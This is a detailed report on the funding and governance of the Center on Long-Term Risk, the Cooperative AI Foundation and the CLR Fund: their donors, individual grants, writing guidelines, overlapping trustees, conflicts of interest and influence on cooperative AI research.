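Timothy Chan was not an established researcher but received about $103,000 over three years, more than Oesterheld. The first grant, £4,500, paid for four months in Beijing among people working on global priorities. The fund's managers made it mainly because Chan was seriously committed to reducing s-risks. The fund then paid $85,144 for a master's course that teaches computer science to graduates of other subjects. By 2024 Chan was working on tests of whether AI models are inclined to punish, and the fund paid another £9,000 for this work.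 The fund had hoped to start careers like this, but it took a large investment in someone with little research to judge.

### What the managers doubted

The managers were open about their doubts over some grants. In 2019 four applicants asked for $75,000 to model whether cooperation could slow a race to build AI. One outside reviewer was tentatively negative, and another doubted that such models were yet useful for understanding AI races. The managers also thought the applicants had not made good use of criticism. The managers gave them $20,000, mainly to help them learn, and encouraged them to consider other research.

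Jaime Sevilla received $12,147 that year for a model of when it is urgent to act. The managers thought the work was not a priority for reducing s-risks and might have rejected it if Sevilla's draft paper on quantum computing had not impressed them. They also gave Wild Animal Initiative $39,200 for research they thought lay outside the fund's main priorities, partly because of "the currently large amount of funding available". The fund therefore had more money in 2019 than good applications in its own field, as CAIF would in 2024.

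In 2020 the managers granted $47,409 to the charity Animal Ethics, though they had not investigated it very thoroughly. They thought that concern for wild animals might improve people's moral outlook, but that careless activists could do harm, for example by campaigning to destroy rainforests to reduce the number of animals that suffer there. They trusted Animal Ethics to avoid this, but planned to reconsider the whole area before giving any more.

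The fund is less informative about results. Only one of its 46 entries names finished work that came from the grant, Paul Rapoport's essay *Infra-bayesian Agents Play Population Games for Fabulous Prizes*. A donor who wants to know what Wellman's or Stiennon's grant achieved has to look through their later publications and guess which ones the money made possible.

The fund has also stopped explaining its grants. It gave reasons for all 20 of the grants it began paying before 2022, which account for 71% of the money. For the 26 since then, it gives only a line or two about the purpose. Most of these are small, and a £1,200 grant doesn't need a long justification, but they include Chan's $85,144 and £43,000 for a year-long project on how soon advanced AI might arrive. The managers may have had doubts about these grants as well, but donors can no longer read about those doubts.

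## What did Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others add?

CLR has also taken money from funders outside the Swiss circle who have broader aims. Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million for EAF in July 2019, when EAF still housed CLR's research, and in 2021 SFF listed a grant of $1,218,000 from Jaan Tallinn to CLR. Both sums were large for CLR, though much smaller than the $15 million for CAIF. Open Philanthropy also had views on how suffering-focused people should write.

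### An ambivalent million

Open Philanthropy spread its grant over two years, so each year's share was about half of EAF's $994,000 budget for 2020. In its announcement, *Effective Altruism Foundation*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the aim of preventing suffering but thought speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. It had therefore "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date", although it liked some projects without reservation. EAF's staff read the announcement before it went online.

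A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on "shared objectives between different value systems" in their approach to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. For example, people who fear extinction and people who fear suffering both have reason to prevent a war between AI systems. They don't share the goal of persuading readers that the future will contain more misery than happiness, since readers who agree may care less about whether humanity survives.

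Open Philanthropy counted the grant as support for the effective altruism community, so the grant is weak evidence of how highly the funder rated EAF's research on AI. Good Ventures' shorter record of the same grant, *Effective Altruism Foundation*, includes the purpose but not the ambivalence.

### Two sets of guidelines

EAF had been drafting rules for writers since March 2019. Its worry was that a reader who came to expect a terrible future might decide that human extinction would be a good thing, and try to bring it about. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, identified three beliefs that are dangerous in combination:

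- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- One should always do whatever has the best expected results by one's own values, even against common sense and the views of most other people.
- One should take one's ideas literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

EAF already argued against the second belief, and it did not want to discourage the third in general because taking ideas seriously is central to effective altruism. In its guidelines, it therefore addressed the first by asking writers to do less to promote a pessimistic view of the future. It recommended describing practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". It asked writers who still wanted to discuss the deeper questions to go beyond academic norms in presenting the other side. The guidelines covered everything from social media to scholarly publications.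 EAF told writers to choose honesty wherever it conflicted with cooperation.

Nick Beckstead, one of the two people at Open Philanthropy who investigated the grant, wrote a matching document for organisations that focus on extinction, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019). The guidelines advised them to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a tragic future, to point out when an argument assumes that future lives will be good on average, and to consider asking Jonas Vollmer or Lukas Gloor to comment on major works. Open Philanthropy, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord endorsed the document.

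A commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2020 thought this trade was uneven. The commenter argued that people who value happiness and suffering equally already have reason to worry about s-risks and so give up little by mentioning them, whereas suffering-focused writers had to weaken the case for their own values. The foundation replied that both documents recommended moral uncertainty, that balanced writing would win over more people, and that most of the feedback had been positive.

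The commenter was right about the content. Beckstead asked his readers to add a topic, while EAF asked its readers to say less about one of their central claims. But EAF valued what it got in return. Stefan Torges, its co-director, told one researcher that EAF had been able to comment on important 80,000 Hours material and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. Beckstead had also invited people to EAF's May 2019 workshop near San Francisco. The 21 researchers who attended included some from DeepMind and OpenAI.

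### Did the money depend on the guidelines?

The researcher was Simon Knutsson, a philosophy PhD student in Stockholm who had worked for CLR under its earlier name. He objected to the guidelines, left the organisation and published the most detailed criticism of the grant (Knutsson, 2019). He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without EAF's guidelines. He also reported being told, in essence, that he could probably get funding himself if he followed them.

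Other evidence supports part of this account. EAF said it worked with Beckstead on the guidelines, and its document includes examples he wrote. EAF also said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and cited Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. Vollmer and colleagues listed "increased access to large donors" among the benefits of cooperation.

None of this proves that the grant was conditional. Knutsson asked both organisations whether it was. Open Philanthropy answered that it had nothing to add to its grant page, according to Knutsson's summary of the e-mails, and Torges told Knutsson that he could not share more. A formal condition might have made little difference anyway, since Open Philanthropy said openly that it wanted to encourage this kind of change and EAF had begun making it before the award.

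This case is more troubling than the usual terms funders set, which a charity can refuse by turning down the money. The guidelines were also meant for people whom neither organisation paid, and both documents were private at first. In July 2019, Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. The paper criticised moral views of the kind Beckstead had defended. Knutsson said no and Torges dropped the matter. The question was polite, but Torges's organisation was receiving $1 million on the recommendation of a funder whose investigator disagreed with the paper.

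Knutsson had a stake in the dispute because EAF's guidelines link to that paper. He doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Classical utilitarianism, which values happiness and suffering equally, can imply that it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, and nobody had asked its supporters to promote it less. Beckstead's guidelines did address extremism by recommending that writers discuss moral uncertainty and the dangers of acting alone, but they left his own side's central claim intact.

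EAF sent its guidelines to the most active writers on the subject and published them in late 2019, after some people in the community asked for more openness. It admitted it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner. It had already been moving from public moral advocacy to research for other reasons, and the guidelines reinforced that shift.

### Jaan Tallinn's $1.2 million

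SFF instead recruits a panel of recommenders, who estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. A recommender might think the first $500,000 for a charity would be very valuable and the next $500,000 much less so. The funders then decide how far to trust each recommender, and software uses these judgements to simulate how the money would be spent. The funders can adjust the results before settling on their grants.

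SFF designed this process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about. In a simplified version, a funder gives six recommenders $1 million each to allocate. If one assigns $600,000 to a charity and the other five assign it nothing, the charity gets $600,000, whereas a majority vote would have given it nothing. The process suits an organisation like CLR, which a few people consider exceptionally important and many others do not.

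In the second half of 2021, six recommenders advised Tallinn and two other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,218,000 from Tallinn for CLR's general support, with no more specific purpose stated. This grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's grant to CLR. It was also the second-largest in the round and made up about 13% of the $9.6 million listed. GovAI received less than half as much as CLR. The list also includes $83,000 for the Modeling Cooperation project.

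SFF warned that some of the listed grants might fall through, but CLR has since named SFF among its donors. The receiving charity was EAF's American affiliate. This makes it harder to estimate what Macroscopic gave CLR, because EAF was probably one of the related parties that provided £2.73 million in CLR's first eighteen months as a charity. If that sum included Tallinn's money, roughly a third of it came from him, and Macroscopic could have given at most about £1.8 million of it.

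### The shortfall of 2022

By late 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was short of money. It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. These and other savings stretched its reserves to six months. In its appeal to donors, CLR blamed "recent events" and did not name FTX, the exchange whose failure had just frozen some of Macroscopic's money.

| Goal | Amount | Months of reserves | What it would allow |
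|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $750,000 | 9 | Time to seek a grant from a large institution |
| Main | $2,170,000 | 12 | Reversing some of the cuts |
| Stretch | $3,180,000 | 15 | A slightly larger team |

The minimal goal works out at $250,000 for each extra month. At that rate, CLR's six months of reserves were worth about $1.5 million. Adding the main goal would have given CLR $3.67 million for twelve months, or about $306,000 a month. On these figures, the main goal was so much larger than the minimal one because it would have let CLR spend about a fifth more each month than its reduced budget allowed.

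The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had made the problem worse by spending £567,000 on improving its office. According to its first accounts, CLR needed about £430,000 to operate for three months, so the office money would have covered nearly four months. When its leaders approved the building work, they could not have predicted FTX's failure, but they knew how much CLR depended on one donor.

The timing was also bad for finding a replacement. CLR wanted a grant from a large institution in the first half of 2023. Open Philanthropy, an obvious candidate, had paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022 while it worked out a higher standard for grants. Karnofsky (2023) announced the end of the pause on 30 January in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*.

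One potential donor asked whether a $1,000 gift would be wasted if CLR missed its goals. CLR replied that the gift would be wasted only if CLR became insolvent soon afterwards, which it thought very unlikely.

### A quick recovery

CLR ended 2023 with a surplus of more than £1 million. The table compares what CLR expected to raise with what happened. CLR's first accounts start in July 2021, but it took over EAF's research only at the end of that year, so most of the spending in the first row was in 2022.

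| Period | Expected donations | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | – | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | £2.06 million | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
| 2024 | £2.3 million to £3.0 million | £2.31 million | £2.36 million |

The expected donations for 2023 come from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Budget* for that year, and the range for 2024 comes from the two versions in CLR's next *Budget*. The lower figure in that range was CLR's median forecast, and it was almost exactly right.

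In dollars, the 2023 income was about $3.8 million, more than even the stretch goal. This figure does not measure what the appeal raised, because some of the money may have been on its way before the appeal, and gifts that arrived in December 2022 are counted in the earlier accounts.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) recorded £3,020,753 in grants from institutions in 2023, or 99% of its income, and only £8,904 in donations. Individual supporters gave more than £8,904, because EAF also collected donations for CLR and passed them on. The accounts do not show how much of the grant money each donor gave, so Macroscopic may have paid for most of the recovery itself.

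The donors who restored CLR's main budget did little to restore the CLR Fund, which supported outside researchers. CLR had expected to receive £160,000 for the fund in 2023 but received £40,790. The fund made £31,533 in grants from CLR's own accounts, and EAF paid another £63,900 on its recommendation.

By the end of 2024, money was no longer CLR's main constraint. It had about £2.6 million in net assets, excluding equipment, according to the Charity Commission. That would have covered about thirteen months of spending at the 2024 rate, compared with its target of twelve. CLR also spent less on staff than planned. Its staff bill was £857,000, while even the cheaper version of its budget allowed £1.0 million for salaries alone.

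In its next appeal, for 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) sought $400,000, an eighth of its stretch goal from three years earlier. It planned to hire up to four researchers and a community coordinator. Staff departures had disrupted its work in 2024 and 2025, and even with funding, it can't quickly replace experienced researchers.

### The donors CLR names

The Center on Long-Term Risk currently lists four institutional donors on its website, without amounts: Macroscopic, Open Philanthropy, SFF and Community Foundation Ireland. Community foundations often manage money for private donors, who recommend where it should go, so Community Foundation Ireland may be passing on money from an individual or family the list doesn't name.

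An older version of the page, with information up to 2024, named three of the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) four current institutional donors as examples, leaving out Macroscopic. CLR acknowledged Macroscopic's support in its audited accounts and had described the funder as vital to its operations, but a reader of the website would have learned only about other donors, such as Open Philanthropy.

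The Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, also appears in the appeal for 2026. It gave a grant alongside CAIF's for CLR's work on what makes AI systems spiteful. CLR is testing whether training a system on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss makes it more inclined to harm others in different settings. Foresight's grant suggests that outsiders were also interested in a question that came from worrying about s-risks.

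### What a second funder is worth

Tallinn's grant was worth roughly £0.9 million, about a tenth of all the money CLR received from its registration in 2021 to the end of 2024. Open Philanthropy's grant was more important when it arrived, because EAF then relied on few donors.

A well-known funder can also make others take a charity seriously. That effect is harder to trace at CLR. The researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI came to EAF's workshop two months before the grant, so Beckstead's introductions probably mattered more than the money. Open Philanthropy's public ambivalence also weakened its endorsement. Three years later Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, endorsed CLR more warmly for its appeal, writing that it worked on what he saw as "the most important areas for reducing future suffering". Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was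 glad that someone was doing CLR's job but thought it spent effort on "obvious dead-ends". Both comments show that people with a different focus had engaged with the work, which may matter more to CLR than unqualified praise from friends.

The conditions attached to outside money can help or hurt grantees. Open Philanthropy pushed EAF to explain itself to people with other values, and research on AI conflict is easier to explain to them than a theory about why the future will be bad. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules require grantees by default to release their intellectual property openly, whereas CLR keeps much of its research private because it thinks that drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful. The fund allows exceptions where openness would do damage, but CLR would have to argue for one. Macroscopic shares CLR's concerns and would probably need less persuading.

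The last benefit is that a charity with more than one donor is less likely to lose all its income at once. Suppose each donor has a one-in-five chance of stopping in a given year. A charity with one donor then has a 20% chance of losing all its income. With two equal donors who decide independently, that chance falls to 4%, and the chance of losing half is 32%. The average loss is still 20%, but a charity can survive losing half its income far more easily than losing all of it.

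That calculation assumes that the donors' fortunes are unrelated, but those of CLR's donors are linked. Macroscopic, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supports Open Philanthropy, all invested in Anthropic's first funding round. They may have sold some of those shares since, and Moskovitz's fortune comes mainly from Facebook. Still, a collapse in the value of AI companies could reduce all three donors' capacity to give, much as the failure of FTX hurt several funders at once. A donor whose wealth came from farmland or shipping would protect CLR against this risk better than another technology investor would.

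### When one gift replaces another

A gift to a charity can lead its other donors to give less. If CLR needed $2 million and Macroscopic covered whatever other donors didn't, a $500,000 gift from SFF's donors would reduce Macroscopic's contribution from $2 million to $1.5 million. CLR would still have $2 million, and the $500,000 would in effect go to whatever Macroscopic funded next.

If a gift *G* leads other donors to cut their own giving by a share *d* of that amount, the charity gains only (1 − *d*)*G*. The results for Tallinn's $1,218,000 are below.

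| Share withdrawn by other donors | Extra money for CLR | Money freed for the other donors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,218,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $609,000 | $609,000 |
| 100% | $0 | $1,218,000 |

Whether displacement is bad depends on what the other donors do with the money they save. A suffering-focused donor might be happy for Macroscopic to spend its savings on animal welfare or on research into malevolent leaders. Tallinn might be less happy to see his money replaced in this way, since CLR was the organisation his advisers had examined. Open Philanthropy faced the same problem in 2019. It wanted to encourage a particular approach at EAF, but its grant could also have freed EAF's existing donors to pay for work that Open Philanthropy felt ambivalent about.

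Displacement is more likely when a charity aims for a fixed level of reserves. In late 2019 EAF had $1,305,000, enough for fifteen months, and asked for $185,000 to reach eighteen. Donors who read that appeal could see the need was nearly met and give elsewhere. If EAF had needed another $500,000, the amount Open Philanthropy was giving each year, it would presumably have asked the same few donors, and some might have agreed. EAF also had $600,000 in its grantmaking fund that it had not managed to give away.

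CLR had to cut its budget and its staff's pay in 2022, which is evidence that donors don't always fill one another's gaps. Its income recovered within a year, though, so donors may replace one another over a year or two but not over a few months. Outsiders can't tell how much of the recovery came from new money without knowing who gave in 2023.

Donors can also each wait for the other to pay. Suppose two funders both value CLR's work at 10 and it costs 6. If they split the cost, each gains 7. If one pays alone, it gains 4 and the other gains 10. If both wait, CLR closes and neither gains anything. CLR studies this kind of bargaining failure in AI systems, and funders can avoid it by telling each other what they plan to give.

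SFF now tries to draw in other donors with matching pledges. Under a 2-to-1 pledge of up to $100,000, each dollar from an outside donor brings two more, so the charity has to raise $50,000 elsewhere to collect all of it. This gives other donors a reason to give more, rather than less, when SFF's funders step in. But if the funder would have given the $100,000 anyway, the pledge adds only the outside money it attracts, and the charity could lose part of the $100,000 if it raises too little elsewhere. SFF says the scheme is meant to make its grantees more independent and to encourage donors who want to give more.

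### Who else pays for research on many AI systems?

Macroscopic provided nearly all the known money for CAIF's first few years and for FOCAL's founding. FOCAL researchers may also hold grants through Carnegie Mellon, as academics usually do, and those would not appear in Macroscopic's or CAIF's announcements.

The largest known change came in June 2026, with the $10 million call for research on interacting AI agents. None of CAIF's partners in the call is suffering-focused. Two of them, Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm, belong to a company that builds such agents, so they have practical reasons to want this research.

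Multi-agent safety researchers could also apply to SFF's main round, though none of SFF's rounds is reserved for their field. Tallinn planned to distribute $14 million to $28 million in the main round for 2026, and another $6 million to $12 million in rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

The new partners' money could also displace Macroscopic's. Suppose the partners paid for $2.5 million of research a year through CAIF. If Macroscopic kept giving $3.0 million, CAIF would have $5.5 million a year. But if Macroscopic decided that the research no longer needed its money, and paid only for CAIF's costs other than grants and fellowships (about $0.9 million in 2024), CAIF would have $3.4 million, $0.4 million more than before the partners arrived.

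## How far do the funders and the funded overlap?

Macroscopic and CLR have shared leaders since CLR became a charity in 2021, and current trustees and former staff of CLR run the CLR Fund. CAIF is more independent. It has had only one trustee at a time from the donors' circle, and the rest have come from universities, government and AI companies.

When the same person has duties to a funder and to a charity it funds, outsiders need to know what rules apply. Overlap alone isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because donors often join the boards of charities they support and a small field has few people to choose from.

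### People and posts

Everyone in this table has held at least two posts in the network. The dates for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) come from its accounts and from the Charity Commission's *Trustees CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*. CLR names the fund managers who decided each grant.

| Person | Macroscopic | CLR and the CLR Fund | CAIF and FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruairi Donnelly | Co-founder; president of the board in June 2023 | Chair of CLR, 7 July 2021 to 3 July 2023 | CAIF trustee until 6 June 2025 |
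| Jesse Clifton | Grantmaking officer by late 2025 | Led CLR's conflict research, then executive director from August 2023 to late 2024 | CAIF trustee since 6 June 2025 |
| Jonas Vollmer | Board and management in June 2023 | CLR trustee since 7 July 2021; fund manager, 2018 to 2021 | – |
| Daniel Kestenholz | Board in June 2023 | CLR trustee, 7 July to 15 September 2021 | – |
| Emery Cooper | – | CLR lead researcher until August 2023; fund manager since 2021 | Joined FOCAL after CLR |
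| Stefan Torges | – | CLR operations director until June 2023; trustee since July 2023; fund manager since 2021 | – |
| Tobias Baumann | – | CLR trustee since 1 December 2021; fund manager by June 2022 | – |
| Vincent Conitzer | – | – | Head of FOCAL; CAIF adviser |

CLR registered as an English charity with Donnelly, Vollmer and Kestenholz as its three trustees. By June 2023 all three were on Macroscopic's four-person board. CLR's trustees elect new trustees, so people from the circle also decided who would join them.

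Vollmer is still a CLR trustee and may still work for its funder, Macroscopic. Scene Wiki's *Jonas Vollmer*, quoting the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes him as a venture capitalist there, but a wiki is weak evidence of his current job.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a grantee, has also advised funders. It reported in its first accounts that its staff had advised on the founding of CAIF and helped to administer it early on. CLR had also advised Macroscopic on grantmaking. A grantee that advises on grants can steer money towards its own field or even towards itself, and CLR did not say which grants it had advised on.

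Related parties provided 81% of CLR's income in its first eighteen months, 54% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Macroscopic did not necessarily give less. Donnelly left CLR's board halfway through 2023, and CLR may then have stopped counting Macroscopic as a related party. EAF was also winding down.

The Center on Long-Term Risk does not name these donors, and its 2023 accounts do not list who gave the £1,631,234.

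### CAIF's board

These are the trustees from outside the donors' circle, according to CAIF's accounts and the Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*.

| Trustee | Main position | Dates on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Researcher at Google DeepMind; president of GovAI | Since 30 June 2021; chair until 14 May 2025 |
| Gillian Hadfield | Professor at Johns Hopkins University | Since 30 June 2021; chair since 15 May 2025 |
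| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer of Microsoft | Founding trustee; probably left between July 2025 and May 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Founding trustee; left on 1 March 2025 |
| Audrey Tang | Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister | Since 15 May 2025 |
| Thore Graepel | Researcher at Google DeepMind; professor at University College London | Since 2 October 2025 |

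The Cooperative AI Foundation still lists Horvitz on its website, but he is no longer on the official register. Of the five remaining trustees, only Clifton is from the donors' circle.

Clifton joined on the day Donnelly left, which suggests that CAIF and Macroscopic treat one seat as Macroscopic's. No such right appears in CAIF's accounts, and Clifton was a strong candidate anyway, having written the 2020 research agenda on AI conflict and run CLR. The arrangement could still become awkward soon, because CAIF will need a new funding commitment when the founding grant runs out. As a trustee, Clifton must do what is best for CAIF, but Macroscopic employs Clifton to find good uses for its money. The same person should not help CAIF ask for a grant and also help Macroscopic decide whether to make it.

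CAIF's grant to Mia Taylor at CLR is a smaller example. Taylor belonged to Clifton's research group in 2022. The grant was large enough to need the trustees' approval, and whenever they gave it, the board included someone with close ties to CLR, either Donnelly (until 6 June 2025) or Clifton (from then on). That trustee could have stood aside from the decision. The Charity Commission lists a conflicts policy for CAIF, but this doesn't show whether they did.

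Conitzer advises the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which has also funded his lab, FOCAL. The committee that recommends CAIF's grants includes outside advisers, but CAIF does not name them in its accounts. If Conitzer was one of them, he should have had no part in decisions about FOCAL.

Google DeepMind now has more people among CAIF's trustees and advisers than Macroscopic does. It employs two of the five trustees and three of the seven advisers, and it is a partner in the $10 million call for research. As CAIF finds new funders, its overlap with Macroscopic could therefore be replaced by one with DeepMind, whose interests are more commercial.

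### Amodei and the Anthropic shares

For at least part of Amodei's time as a trustee, CAIF's main funder, Macroscopic, owned shares in his company, Anthropic. This gave Amodei a reason to keep Macroscopic happy, perhaps by going along with what it wanted from CAIF. The incentive was probably weak, because Macroscopic was one of several investors and could not simply demand its money back. Macroscopic also had a financial reason to dislike research that might embarrass Anthropic.

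Regulation created a more direct conflict of interest. In 2024 CAIF helped draft the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, and later drafts included most of the passages it proposed on the risks of many AI systems interacting. Anthropic, which Amodei ran, had a direct interest in those rules, as would anyone who owned its shares. But CAIF argued for the code to cover more risks, which would tend to mean more work for companies like Anthropic, so the result shows no sign that either interest influenced CAIF.

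CAIF, which keeps its reserves in cash, could not profit from the shares, and none of the grants in its 2023 and 2024 accounts went to Anthropic. CAIF also could not have done much to raise the value of Macroscopic's stake, because it spends about £2 million a year and Anthropic's value depends on its products and on investors' expectations. CAIF did not give a reason for Amodei's departure in its accounts.

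### The CLR Fund's safeguards

The CLR Fund may not make grants to CLR or its affiliated projects. This rule mattered most before mid-2023, when Cooper and Torges were managing the fund while working for CLR. It still allows some grants that may benefit CLR indirectly. In 2024, the fund gave $3,000 to Dylan Xu and £3,200 to Niels Warncke for joint projects with CLR staff. Both later became fellows at CLR, but neither had started there yet, so the grants complied with the rule. The sums were small, but they paid for work that CLR might otherwise have had to fund itself.

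The current managers are Baumann, Cooper and Torges, and a majority of them must approve each grant. Baumann and Torges are both CLR trustees, so together they can outvote Cooper, who used to be one of CLR's lead researchers. It is reasonable for a charity's trustees to control money that donors gave it, but none of the managers comes from outside CLR.

Majority voting prevents more mistakes when the voters judge independently. Suppose each of three managers has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a weak application. If they judge independently, the chance that at least two approve it is about 10%. If all three rely on the same impression of the applicant, the chance stays at 20%.

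The fund has also disclosed when its managers knew a grantee. Johannes Treutlein and Tobias Pulver, who received $65,397, were both former CLR staff. When the fund first supported each of them, two of its three managers had worked with the applicant. The fund said it had "carefully considered the potential conflict of interest" and that the third manager was also in favour. If the other two had stood aside, the third would have decided alone, so adding an outside manager or two would make it easier for managers to recuse themselves from decisions about former colleagues.

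The fund's disclosure about Kaj Sotala was less complete. It noted that he was a former employee and explained why a grant suited his research better than a job at CLR, but did not say whether any manager had worked with him. It was more open about Wild Animal Initiative, noting that the charity was formed by a merger involving a project once housed at EAF.

The fund made these disclosures in its explanations of its grants, which it stopped writing for new grants in 2022. Sylvester Kollin has since received £42,180, most of it for a master's degree at the London School of Economics. Kollin co-wrote a 2023 paper with Clifton and another CLR researcher. Neither was a fund manager, so the earlier practice might not have required a disclosure. But a donor who reads only the list of grants would not learn of the connection.

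CLR also has a general policy on trustees' conflicts of interest, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*. The entry does not include the policy's requirements or how often a trustee has stood aside.

### What a close network is good for

People who have worked with an applicant know things that don't appear on a CV. Pulver had left CLR for AI governance because he thought it would suit him better, and the fund paid for a master's degree in Zurich to help him switch. Two managers had seen his work first-hand. The fund had much less information about an outsider such as Nisan Stiennon.

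Inside knowledge is especially useful when research is private. In late 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk said it had not shared "a significant majority" of that year's work on AI conflict with its intended readers. Outside donors had little of it to judge, but Donnelly and Vollmer, as trustees, could ask to see the rest.

The fund also called grants within its existing network "particularly cost-effective for us to make". This is plausible, because assessing a former colleague takes far less time than running an open call like CAIF's. But the fund was describing its own effort, and saving effort is an advantage only if the people it already knows do work about as good as that of the strangers it might have found.

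The field also has few people. In 2022 CLR had individual contact with more than 150 potential contributors and thought that perhaps five to ten of them could become really valuable. With so few recruits, the same people will sit on several boards whether or not the founders intend it.

### What a close network can miss

Funders normally help check whether a charity spends its money well. In 2022, when CLR's board considered decisions about its costly new London office, Donnelly chaired the board and Vollmer was a member. If Macroscopic later wanted to question the spending, it would have been questioning a decision its own leaders had helped oversee.

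The overlap did not prevent CLR's expensive mistake with the office, though a more independent board might also have approved the office. Nor did the overlap prevent the shortfall later that year, even though Donnelly presumably knew more about Macroscopic's losses than an outside trustee would have.

Shared assumptions are harder to trace in accounts. Most people in the first table had worked for CLR or EAF, where concern about s-risks was the starting point. But outsiders' doubts contributed to the fund's decision to cut its 2019 grant for modelling AI races, and in 2022 advice from alignment researchers led CLR to pay more attention to some areas. CLR has to seek out such criticism, though, because its published work doesn't always attract it. CLR said its 2022 series on reducing AI conflict "didn't get much engagement".

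The evidence that the network shuts out newcomers is mixed. The three grantees whom the fund identifies as former CLR staff received about $260,000, or 16% of all the money it has given. They averaged about $87,000 each, compared with about $32,000 for each of the other grants, partly because two of them were paying for degrees. But three people who had never worked for CLR, Michael Wellman, Arif Ahmed and Stiennon, received about $414,000 between them, including the fund's largest grant.

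Getting funded may be harder for someone without a track record. Riley Harris, a master's student in Adelaide, applied to the fund's first open round in 2019 and received $5,000 for conferences and summer schools. One manager was unsure that Harris could learn s-risk research quickly or do outstanding original work. A month later, Pulver received $63,456. The two had asked for different things, so the amounts aren't directly comparable, but Pulver had already worked with the managers and so had a chance to settle such doubts.

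Beginners could also win grants by showing commitment. The fund cited "strong commitment to CLR's mission" when it paid for Winston Oswald-Drummond's college consultant, and gave the same reason for supporting an anonymous recipient who wanted time to think about a career. This opens the network to people with few achievements, but they are likely to share the managers' values already. Wellman and Ahmed, whom the fund chose mainly for their academic work, are more likely to tell the managers something they don't expect.

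## Did the donors shape what was researched?

Macroscopic and CLR did not create the field of cooperative AI, which predates their support. They probably helped it grow, but that effect is hard to measure. There are fewer signs that they turned it towards the problems that worried them than one might expect when a single donor provides 99% of a foundation's income.

### The ideas came first

| Date | Event |
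|---|---|
| August 2019 | Allan Dafoe and his co-authors write the first draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* |
| September 2019 | Macroscopic enters the Basel commercial register |
| January 2020 | CLR publishes Jesse Clifton's agenda on AI conflict |
| June 2020 | Organisers circulate a plan for a workshop on cooperative AI |
| December 2020 | The workshop takes place at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and the paper reaches its current form |
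| May 2021 | Macroscopic's $15 million commitment becomes public |

The first draft of GovAI's paper predates the grant's announcement by about 21 months and Macroscopic's registration by a month. CLR published Clifton's agenda five months after that draft, so neither document can have resulted from the grant.

Dafoe was then at Oxford, and the other seven authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They drew on decades of research. Computer scientists had simulated groups of interacting agents since the 1970s and built automated auctions and negotiators in the 1990s. In 1997 Sarit Kraus argued that researchers should study agents whose interests partly conflict, as well as teams with one goal. By mid-2020 a DeepMind team that included two of the paper's authors, Thore Graepel and Yoram Bachrach, had trained agents to play a version of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances between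 rival powers.

The authors also had their own reason for wanting a new field. Many of the best-known successes in multi-agent AI were in games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and cooperation is impossible. In a citation analysis, the authors found that around 10% to 15% of machine learning papers' multi-agent citations were to research on situations of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. Someone with no interest in s-risks could conclude from these figures that AI researchers were neglecting cooperation.

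Another group had a similar idea at about the same time, so the idea probably didn't depend on any one donor. In November 2020 the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research in the US, produced a paper on AI and cooperation that dealt mostly with people and machines working together.

The dates don't rule out informal influence. Researchers from DeepMind attended EAF's workshop in May 2019, three months before the first draft, and could have picked up ideas there. The paper contains no evidence of this. Its acknowledgements name about 30 people, including Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, who later became founding trustees of CAIF, but nobody who led CLR or Macroscopic. A footnote on recent related work mentions a safety agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger but not Clifton's. These omissions are some evidence that the two agendas developed separately, though authors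 don't always thank everyone who influenced them.

The organisations involved give different accounts. GovAI writes that the paper "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation", which implies that the ideas led to the funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation says in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* that two papers Graepel co-wrote launched the field. In its appeal for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk told donors that it had "helped to build up the field of Cooperative AI", and gave as an example a 2021 paper by its researcher Julian Stastny and others.

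GovAI, CAIF and CLR each had a reason to give generous credit to themselves or their associates. GovAI was describing a paper by its own president, CAIF was welcoming a trustee, and CLR was raising money. But their accounts don't contradict one another. CLR claimed only to have helped, so academic and company researchers could still have led the field. By then, CLR had published an agenda, trained researchers and assisted with CAIF's early administration.

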